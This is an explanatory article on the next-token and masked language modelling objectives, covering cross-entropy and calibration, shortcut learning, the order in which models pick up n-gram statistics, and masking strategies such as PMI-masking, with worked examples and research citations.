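# Next-token prediction and masked language modelling, and the statistical shortcuts they encourage

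## What do the two training objectives ask a model to do?

A language model is a computer program, today almost always a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. Given "The early bird catches the", it assigns a high probability to "worm", a lower one to "bus" and a tiny one to "of", and does the same for every other possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list in BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 30,000 entries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that splitting a word into tokens can make its letters harder to count, since a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K.

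Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, they take a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts some parts of that text well from other parts. Nobody has to label the text, because it supplies both the input and the correct answer. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning, and it allows corpora to be very large. BERT's had about 3.3 billion words, from books and the English Wikipedia. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then often reward it for responses they prefer.

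Most developers don't want a text predictor for its own sake. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that they pretrain models on prediction because accurate prediction takes a lot of knowledge and skill. To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", for example, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. But a model can also predict a lot of text with statistical shortcuts, and the training loss for a correct prediction is the same however the model arrived at it. How much a model learns skills like multiplication rather than shortcuts depends partly on what exactly the objective scores.

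### Next-token prediction

The dominant objective for large language models, as *NITP* (2026) describes the field, is next-token prediction, also called autoregressive or causal language modelling. It rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is a product of probabilities for one token at a time:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

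The chain rule of probability holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call it the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. It implies that some next-token predictor can in principle represent any kind of text, including text that its writer planned from the end backwards, though training may not find that predictor.

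To train the model, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur. For one text of T tokens, with p for the model's probabilities, it is

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Natural logarithms give the loss in nats. If the next token is "worm" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.105 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. A confidently wrong prediction produces a large loss, and the loss has no upper limit.

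The phrase "next-token prediction" covers two different procedures, which Bachmann and Nagarajan argue should be kept separate. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text is "The early bird catches the worm" and the model, given "The early bird", puts most of its probability on "sings". The loss goes up, but for the next prediction the model still receives "The early bird catches" rather than "The early bird sings".

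Generation works without the true text. The program picks a token from the model's output probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and feeds the longer string back in. Now "sings" stays in the text, and the model bases every later prediction on it. A familiar criticism of language models is that errors build up during this process. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this calculation assumes training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. They argue that on some tasks that require planning, teacher forcing itself prevents the model from becoming one.

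### Masked language modelling

The other objective hides tokens in the middle of a text and trains the model to recover them from the visible tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took the idea from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with the same proverb: from "The ____ bird catches the ____", the model has to recover "early" and "worm". If A is the set of hidden positions and x̄ is the text with the blanks in it, the loss is

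$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} \log p(x_i \mid \bar{x})$$

Masked language modelling blanks out the target tokens because a network that reads in both directions could otherwise simply copy them from its input. Next-token prediction prevents this by hiding the target and everything after it, so Xiao and Zhu treat it as a special case of masking.

BERT's recipe is slightly more involved than plain blanking. For each text, the training program chooses 15% of the tokens at random as prediction targets. It then does one of three things with each chosen token:

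- in 80% of cases it puts a special mask symbol in the token's place ("my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is ____");
- in 10% of cases it puts in a random token ("my dog is apple");
- in 10% of cases it leaves the token as it was.

In all three cases the model has to predict the original token. Devlin and colleagues introduced the mixture because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model, so training only on masks would create a mismatch between training and use. The mixture also means the model has to keep a context-based representation of every token, not only the blanks, because any visible word might be a target or a substitute. Random substitutes make up only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues judged too few to do harm.

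Masked diffusion models extend this objective by drawing a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each training text and dividing the text's summed loss by that rate. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) says this change makes BERT into a proper generative model. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks, predicts all of them, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats, so it can fill in a text in any order.

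Next-token prediction scores the model at every position, whereas BERT's masked training scores it at 15% of them. The masked loss also treats each blank separately, so in the proverb the model predicts "early" without knowing the word in the other blank, even though each word makes the other far more likely.

Actual models are harder to compare because they can differ in more than their training objective. BERT and GPT, OpenAI's next-token model of the same year, had nearly the same architecture apart from which tokens each position could see. But BERT also trained on a second task (deciding whether one passage followed another in the source), had Wikipedia in its corpus while GPT had only books, and processed four times as many words per training step. A difference in their behaviour may therefore come from one of these factors rather than from masking.

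### The loss is lowest at the corpus's own frequencies

Both losses reward the same thing. Take any context c that occurs many times in the corpus. For next-token prediction this is a string of preceding tokens; for masked language modelling it is the visible text around a blank. Let q(w) be the share of cases in which the missing token is w, and p(w) the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

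$$-\sum_w q(w) \log p(w) \;=\; -\sum_w q(w) \log q(w) \;+\; \sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the corpus in that context. It depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. It is never negative. (The divergence is the sum of q log(p/q) with its sign reversed. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, that sum is at most the sum of p − q, which is at most zero.) It equals zero only when p and q agree on every token. The model with the lowest possible loss is therefore the one that reproduces the corpus's conditional probabilities, and any departure from them gives a higher loss, even if it brings the model closer to the truth.

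An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that 60% of the corpus's continuations of "The capital of Australia is" say Canberra, which is correct, and 40% say Sydney. Treat each name as one token. These are the losses of five possible predictors:

| Probability on Canberra | Probability on Sydney | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.984 |
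| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.848 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The best predictor assigns the two cities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that assigns all its probability to the right answer gets the worst score in the table. Assigning 0.5 to each city scores better than assigning 0.9 to Canberra.

The answer a user sees depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, it answers Canberra every time, and the user never sees the corpus's errors. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it answers Sydney four times in ten. If the shares were reversed, always picking the most probable token would give the wrong city every time. The wording of the prompt also matters, because the probabilities are conditional on the entire context. After "Geography exam, answer key:" the share of Canberra in the corpus might be close to 100%, and the best predictor would match that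 share. Marks and colleagues describe early chatbots as working this way, with developers writing a prompt whose most probable continuation happened to be a helpful reply.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses the same decomposition for whole answers and concludes that pretraining naturally yields calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur in the data. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. If a model gives too little total probability to the strings it rates above some threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. Training should therefore not settle until a model flexible enough to make that adjustment has made it. As supporting evidence, they cite OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

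None of this depends on reading from left to right. Nie and colleagues argue that much of what people credit to next-token prediction, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, comes from fitting the distribution of text, whatever method is used. The argument also applies to masked diffusion, since *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) shows that the masked diffusion loss is a weighted average of masked language modelling losses.

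There are two qualifications. First, most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a model can't look up how often each continuation follows them. It has to estimate this from similar contexts, and a real model only approximates the best predictor. Second, the result covers only training with this loss. Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, keeps the loss but changes the text, so the target becomes the frequencies in those examples. Reinforcement learning drops that target and raises the probability of whatever earns reward, however rare it was in the corpus. In the Australian case, a reward for correct answers would push 0.6 towards 1, which is what the user wants. But according to Xie and colleagues, the same pressure makes models overconfident where the answer is in doubt. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, further on example answers,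 its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning on the same data made its confidence less reliable.

### Shortcuts, and how prediction and the intended task come apart

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow this pattern. It fails when the stars and moons swap positions, because it learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

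At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Test pictures from the same source, called in-distribution, can't distinguish these rules. That takes out-of-distribution pictures, which come from a source where shape, size and position no longer go together. A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training data but fails where it and the intended rule give different answers. People decide which rule is intended, since the pictures don't determine it. Geirhos and colleagues list the architecture, the loss function and the optimisation method as causes of shortcuts alongside the data. They note that a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, could not have learned the position rule.

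The definition is harder to apply to language models because a pretrained model gets its intended task after training, from a user who may want a fact, a translation or a proof. The star-and-moon network had one task from the start. Even a model that predicts the corpus perfectly can be following the wrong rule for the user's task. Prediction and the intended task can differ in three ways.

**The best possible predictor of the corpus is not what the user wants**, as in the Australian example. The model has learned exactly what the loss rewards, and a larger model or a longer training run would only bring its probabilities closer to 0.6 and 0.4. The objective and the data cause the problem together, since the same loss would favour the right answer if the corpus always had Canberra. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models repeat errors from their training text, and note that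 post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

**Training can settle on an easier rule than the best predictor.** The same paper gives the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A rule that uses only the two words before the gap, "out of", cannot tell whether "her" or "his" comes next, and if the two sentences are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often had only the last two words as input. A modern network has the whole sentence, but it may still not learn to use the pronoun. Using it would lower the training loss, so here the objective favours the behaviour the user wants. When a model fails to learn that behaviour, the cause is the architecture, the optimisation or too little data, sometimes combined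 with the way the objective presents the text. A masked model has the same problem if it fills a blank from a stock phrase around it and ignores the rest of the sentence.

**The training objective can omit a prediction the user needs.** The training loss is an average over the contexts that occur in the corpus. A context that never occurs has no weight in the loss, so the model's output there depends on how it generalises. If a corpus only states a fact in the form "A is B", next-token training scores the model on B given A and never on A given B. Nie and colleagues blame left-to-right training for the weakness of standard models on tasks that run backwards. Masked training scores each blank separately, so its loss has no term for whether the predicted words agree with each other. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model that fills two blanks in the same step and writes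 "she sell", where each word is a reasonable guess for its own blank.

A model can also make errors because the corpus lacks a fact. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, the model can't work it out from a rule, so any answer is a guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors occur even when the corpus itself contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

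These cases can produce the same output. A model that gives "Sydney" as Australia's capital may be matching a corpus in which "Sydney" follows that context. It may instead be relying on how often "Sydney" and "Australia" appear together, while ignoring a context that points to Canberra. Or its training data may have included the fact only in sentences that begin with "Canberra". To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what follows that context in the corpus, whether a better predictor was available, and whether training ever required a prediction in that form.

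## Why are surface statistics learned first?

A pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so the value of a rule depends on how often it applies as well as how much it helps each time. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. One rule uses only the previous word (for example, "the" is likely after "of") and saves 2 nats on each of 900 tokens compared with guessing blindly. Another requires following the passage, for example to work out which of two people did something, and saves 3 nats on each of 10 tokens. The first rule lowers the total loss by 1,800 nats and the second by 30. Although the second rule helps more wherever it applies, a model that has learned only the first already has 98% of the gain available from the two rules.

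This arithmetic shows which rule is worth more. Whether training also finds it sooner depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a toy model that has one parameter per word. If word k makes up a share π of the text and α is the step size, the error in its parameter after t steps is

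$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha \pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}$$

The most frequent word limits the step size, because too large a step makes training unstable. If that word makes up 10% of the text, a step size of 10 removes its error in one step. With the same step size, a word that makes up 0.01% of the text still has 90% of its error after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Developers usually train language models with a different optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. This cancels much of the effect of π. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. The loss therefore determines how much a model gains by learning a rare pattern, but the optimiser strongly affects how long the model takes to learn it.

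Neural networks also tend to learn statistics that involve few variables before those that involve many, which researchers call "distributional simplicity bias". *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) traces one cause in a simplified transformer. The transformer is the architecture behind BERT and GPT, in which each position can draw on information from other positions. In the simplified version, the effect of one context token on the prediction depends on a single weight, whereas the joint effect of two context tokens depends on a product of several weights. If all the weights start near zero, the product is much smaller than a single weight and has a much smaller gradient, so the single-token effects grow first.

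An experiment on artificial sequences whose tokens interacted in groups of four confirmed this. The loss of a three-layer model first levelled off at the lowest value achievable using pairs of tokens, then at the lowest value achievable using groups of three, before falling to its minimum. In this case the order comes from the way the network multiplies its weights, combined with gradient descent.

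### From single words to longer sequences

The simplest statistic of a corpus is how often each word occurs. A model that can't yet use the context gets its lowest loss by always predicting the unigram distribution, which gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found that translation models do this early in training, whatever the input. The models took hundreds or even thousands of updates to learn the unigram distribution, although it can be calculated from word counts and built into the final layer before training starts.

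In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of next-token models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public snapshots from throughout training. They counted single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in Pythia's training corpus and used the counts to generate two kinds of artificial text. In the unigram text, each token is an independent draw at its corpus frequency. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. Each text matches the corpus in the statistic used to generate it and is otherwise as random as possible. A model that relies on token pairs should predict the bigram text well, while one that relies on grammar or topic should do worse because the text has neither.

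The loss on both unigram and bigram text fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. It reached its low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. Belrose and colleagues also generated text from the frequencies of three- and four-token sequences. The loss on these texts never rose, though it levelled off for a while on the three-token text.

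The rise suggests that the models had shifted to using patterns that the artificial text lacks. The second fall probably has a different cause from the first. Late in training, the largest model predicted the end of an artificial sequence better than its beginning, which suggests that it was learning the sequence's statistics from the sequence itself. This ability to learn from the prompt is called in-context learning. The evidence that it caused the second fall is that it appeared at about the step where the loss began to fall again.

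The same paper proves a result that connects these experiments to earlier ones on images, where researchers describe the data by its moments (means, covariances and their higher-order equivalents). Write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The mean of one entry is then the frequency of one token at one position. The mean of a product of two entries is the frequency of a pair:

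$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{2,\text{early}} \cdot x_{3,\text{bird}}\right] = P(\text{token 2 is "early" and token 3 is "bird"})$$

Products of three one-hot entries give the frequencies of token triples, and products of more entries give the frequencies of longer n-grams. A network uses a linear map to turn one-hot vectors into embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes with, so two corpora with the same n-gram frequencies up to length k also have the same embedding moments up to order k. (The n-grams here include sequences with gaps, which the experiments left out.) Belrose and colleagues also argue informally that low orders should be learned first. They write the expected loss as a sum with one term for each moment, and the higher-order terms should be very small at the start of training.

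Pythia models train on next-token prediction, but masked language models also seem to learn simple statistics first. Rende and colleagues made "clones" of a collection of simple children's stories. The clones kept only the interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They then trained a small BERT-style model on the original stories and measured its masked loss on the clones. The loss had largely stopped improving by step 30,000 on the 3-token and 9-token clones, but it was still falling on the 33-token clone when training ended at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model trained on next-token prediction showed the same pattern, and its loss on the simplest clones levelled off within 500 steps. Both models were tiny, and the imperfect method for generating the clones may leave traces of the original text in them. Still, reading from left to right doesn't seem to be the reason models learn simple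 statistics first.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 snapshots of next-token models, spanning 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two training corpora. Besides transformers, they included Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. They took tens of thousands of words in natural sentences that were absent from the training data, and compared the probability each snapshot gave to these words with the words' n-gram probabilities. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, triples, and so on up to sequences of five. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of three architectures trained on identical data correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

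Because these measures overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict a model's log-probability for a word from three quantities: its overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The weights changed in three phases. In the first, the frequency weight rose sharply while the 5-gram weight stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. In the second, the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. In the third, both levelled off. When the frequency weight peaked, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the model's predictions, depending on the model. After the first few dozen training steps (slightly more for the two smallest models), they always explained at least half.

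That share measures how well simple quantities predict the models' behaviour, not how often the models are wrong. Even a perfect predictor of English would correlate strongly with 5-gram probabilities, because the preceding four words carry a lot of information about the next one.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task may be the main cause of the phases, since they appear in every architecture and corpus tested. But every model in the study learned from English text. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that training simply favours patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in natural data tend to be the simple ones. Separating the two explanations would require training models on text in which complex patterns are more common than simple ones.

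### Which predictor gradient descent approaches

The order of learning matters more because a large model can often reach the same training loss with many different parameter settings, which can behave differently on new text. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024), Thrampoulidis worked out which of these settings gradient descent approaches in a simple case, where the model represents each context by a fixed vector and training adjusts only the final layer. This layer is a matrix W that turns the vector into one score (a logit) per token, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

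For the tokens that do follow a context in the corpus, the differences between scores converge to the log-odds. In the Australian example, the score for "Canberra" ends up higher than the score for "Sydney" by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tokens that never follow the context should get a probability of zero. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and they grow without limit. After many steps k,

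$$W_k \approx W^\star + c_k \, W^{\text{mm}}, \qquad c_k \to \infty$$

Here W* matches the log-odds, and W^mm is the smallest matrix that leaves those differences unchanged while scoring every token seen after a context at least 1 higher than every token not seen after it. Gradient descent approaches the direction of W^mm, which gives the largest possible gap between seen and unseen tokens for its size, although many other directions would also drive the probabilities of unseen tokens to zero. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because the loss does not require it.

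The result depends only on the context vectors and on which tokens follow which contexts, and how often. If a statement never occurs after a context, training pushes its probability there towards zero, whether it is true or false. However, the theorem doesn't show that training prefers surface rules. It describes the limit of endless training, so it doesn't show what a model learns first, and Thrampoulidis leaves behaviour on new contexts to later work. The setting is also far from a real language model, which learns its context vectors and usually trains with Adam. One sufficient condition for the result is that the vectors have more dimensions than the corpus has distinct contexts, but real models typically have thousands of dimensions, and their corpora have many millions of contexts.

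### The data can decide which rule wins

Two rules can fit a training text equally well, as they did with the pictures of stars and moons. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) sets up such a case with small transformers trained on next-token prediction. The main task was to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English).

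The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Sentences that distinguish the rules appeared only in the test questions.

Qin and colleagues varied a second task, in which the model repeated a statement. They trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the kind it had trained on. All 50 failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the repeated statements had no clause in the middle, or when there were no statements to repeat. When the repeated statements all had a clause between subject and verb, as in the unicorn sentence above, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

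They explain the difference by what a model needs to predict each kind of sentence. When the verb comes straight after its subject, a word-pair rule is enough to predict the verb's form. When a clause of varying length separates them, the model needs to keep track of the sentence structure, and it can then use that structure for questions too. In terms of the opening example, the clauses in the middle increase the number of tokens on which the more complex rule predicts better than the simpler one.

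Mixed data gave less predictable results. When 10% of the data was simpler sentences, some models settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule, and others switched between them during training. When only 1% of the repeated statements had a clause in the middle, models reliably learned the linear rule, provided that those few sentences were varied enough. Models also needed variety to learn the hierarchical rule. When the statements used fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, models memorised the structures and failed on new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule.

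All these models had the same objective and almost the same architecture, so the differences between them came from the data. The objective may still be necessary, since Qin and colleagues cite work by Ahuja and colleagues in which transformers learned hierarchical rules only when trained on language modelling. The experiments also used artificial sentences from a vocabulary of 72 words, whereas a web corpus contains many kinds of sentence at once. But other abilities depend on the data in a similar way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments by Chan and colleagues where in-context learning appeared only if the same items tended to recur close together and many classes were rare. On evenly spread data, the models stored the associations in their parameters instead.

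### What later training removes and what it leaves

An early preference for word pairs may not last until the end of training. The opening example suggests that it should fade, because once the model has learned the word-pair rule and gained the 1,800 nats, the only gain left is the 30 nats from the semantic rule.

Models drop some of their early rules. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, followed small GPT-2 models through 67 grammar tests, each made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct. On three tests where choosing the more frequent words always gives the wrong answer, a model scored 0% early in training, while guessing would have scored 50%. The scores rose later. On some other tests, scores started high and then fell. One of these can be solved by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself",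 and scores dropped as the models moved away from such simple rules.

Later in training, models often replace surface statistics with more capable strategies. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that masked models acquire an internal syntactic structure that many of their later grammatical abilities depend on. In some experiments like those with the unicorn sentences, transformers switched from the linear to the hierarchical rule long after their accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving. The largest models that Michaelov and colleagues studied moved furthest from single-word frequencies and began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the same phase.

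Other statistics learned early stay in the network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for a small set of parameters that predicts the next token from the current token alone. They froze each model and trained a mask that sets most parameters to zero, optimizing it to match bigram predictions while keeping few parameters. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters gave predictions that correlated with the bigram predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The largest share of these parameters was in the first MLP layer, which processes each position separately and so suits a rule that needs only the current token.

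A search of this kind might find bigram predictions in a network that doesn't use them. Chang and Bergen therefore removed the subnetwork from the full model, which then repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of parameters of the same size had almost no effect. The subnetwork was easiest to extract about 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. It was still there at the end of training, but reproducing the bigram predictions equally well took more parameters. So the model builds on word-pair statistics instead of discarding them. Its final predictions aren't necessarily shortcuts, since the rest of the network can correct an initial prediction made from the current token.

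The regressions give more direct evidence of a lasting bias. Michaelov and colleagues found that even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram estimates would suggest, and the effect was strongest in small models. Part of it may be reasonable, because most five-word sequences are rare, which makes 5-gram estimates noisy, and a good predictor would also take a word's overall frequency into account. However, Michaelov and colleagues cite other studies in which models favour common sequences even where these are wrong. Post-training doesn't necessarily remove such biases. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that frequency biases persist in models' internal representations despite extensive efforts to remove them.

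Whether a model keeps using a surface rule depends largely on how often the rule fails in the training text. Suppose the word-pair rule already predicts nine of the ten semantic tokens as well as the semantic rule would. Learning the semantic rule then lowers the total loss over 1,000 tokens by 3 nats instead of 30. If the two rules make the same predictions on every training example, learning the semantic rule doesn't lower the loss at all, so further training on the same text doesn't favor the semantic rule.

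## What shortcuts does predicting masked words allow?

In masked language modelling, a model can fill a blank using only the words right beside it, a surface rule that rarely fails. At BERT's masking rate of 15%, about 72% of blanks still have both neighbours visible, and these are often enough to predict the missing word.

*PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "To approximate the matrix, we use the eigenvector corresponding to its largest eigenvalue", in which the last word is split into four tokens, e-igen-val-ue. If only the second token is masked, the model can restore "igen" from "e-____-val-ue" without using the rest of the sentence. It has to use the rest of the sentence only when the whole word is masked. If the training program masks each token independently, the other three tokens are all visible in 61% of the cases where "igen" is masked, and all three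 are masked in 0.3%.

The local rule gives the right token here, but a confident, correct prediction produces almost no loss, so the model learns little about how to infer "eigenvalue" from a sentence about matrices.

To measure the cost, Levine and colleagues shrank BERT's vocabulary, which splits more words into pieces and so creates more blanks of the easy kind. They compared ordinary random-token masking with whole-word masking, a later variant of BERT's recipe that hides all the pieces of a word together. They then trained each model further on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, some of which have no answer in the passage. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

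| Vocabulary size | Tokens per word | Random-token masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Some of the decline occurs because the models read only 512 tokens at a time, which hold less text when words are split into more pieces. But this affects both masking methods, and whole-word masking lost only 2.1 points while random-token masking lost 6.5. The data and architecture were the same, so most of the difference comes from the choice of which tokens to mask.

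### Hiding whole collocations

With a normal vocabulary few words get split, and whole-word masking gains only 0.4 points. But the same problem occurs between words. A model needs no more context to fill the blank in "Kuala ____" than in "e-____-val-ue". There are millions of these collocations, groups of words that occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Levine and colleagues find them with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word a followed by a word b, it is

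$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(ab)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \log p(b \mid a) - \log p(b)$$

The second form shows that PMI is the number of nats by which seeing the first word lowers a predictor's training loss on the second, compared with knowing only how common the second word is. Suppose "Kuala" and "Lumpur" each made up one word in a million and always occurred together. Their PMI would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. That is the entire loss on "Lumpur" for a predictor that knows only its frequency, so after seeing "Kuala", the predictor couldn't lower its loss further by using the rest of the sentence.

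A frequent word pair doesn't necessarily have high PMI. In BERT's corpus, "book is" occurs 34,772 times but ranks only around 760,000th by PMI, while "boolean algebra" occurs 849 times and ranks around 16,000th.

Longer phrases need more care. The obvious extension compares a phrase's frequency with the product of its single-word frequencies, but then any phrase that contains a strong pair scores highly. "Kuala Lumpur is" ranks 43,000th among three-word sequences on this measure, well ahead of "editor in chief" at 210,000th. Levine and colleagues instead consider every way of cutting the phrase into shorter pieces, and keep the lowest score:

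$$\text{PMI}(g) = \min_{\sigma} \log \frac{p(g)}{\prod_{s \in \sigma} p(s)}$$

Here g is the phrase, σ is one way of cutting it up and s is one of the resulting pieces. Cutting "Kuala Lumpur is" into "Kuala Lumpur" and "is" leaves two nearly unrelated pieces, so the phrase drops to about 1.6 millionth place. No way of cutting "editor in chief" leaves such unrelated pieces, so it rises to 33,000th.

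PMI-masking treats the 800,000 highest-ranking phrases of two to five words, which cover about half of the corpus, as single units. It still hides 15% of the tokens, but when it selects one of these phrases, it hides the whole phrase. The model can no longer predict "Lumpur" from "Kuala" and has to use the wider context.

After a million training steps, the PMI-masked model scored 81.4 on SQuAD2.0, against 79.6 with random-token masking. It also passed the final score of the best earlier method, random-span masking (80.3), in about half the steps.

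Levine and colleagues tested their models on the original objective by hiding one token at a time in new text and measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Random-token masking scored 2.96, random-span masking 4.30 and PMI-masking 21.85. The ranking was reversed on SQuAD2.0, a question-answering benchmark. The PMI-masked model did poorly on single tokens partly because it was never trained to complete a half-visible collocation. Still, the comparison shows that a model can become much better at filling single blanks without becoming better at answering questions.

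In a later experiment on factual recall, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (*The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, 2023) continued the pretraining of Google's T5-small on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then asked it questions about the passages without showing it the text. Without the extra pretraining, the model answered 51% of the questions exactly right. Relative to that baseline, the share rose by 4.4% with random masking, 8.9% with PMI-masking and 9.4% with masking that favoured named entities. Names are often the answers to the questions, which may explain why hiding them worked as well as hiding collocations.

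### Random spans and higher masking rates

Random-span masking is a simpler way to remove local cues. It hides up to ten words in a row, with the number chosen at random. Models trained this way learned more slowly than those trained with PMI-masking, probably because many spans cover only part of a collocation plus unrelated neighbours. After 2.4 million steps on BERT's original corpus, they had almost caught up, scoring 82.7 on SQuAD2.0 against 83.3. On a corpus more than three times as large, PMI-masking was ahead again, by 84.9 to 83.3 on the held-out test questions.

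Developers can also hide more tokens. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that raising the masking rate from 15% to 40% makes random masking eight times as likely to cover a whole collocation, so that it does so about as often as PMI-masking does at 15%. Large models did best overall at 40%, with gains of 0.3 to 1.8 points on three main tasks, while smaller models did best at 15% or 20%. When each method used its best rate, random masking matched or beat span masking and PMI-masking.

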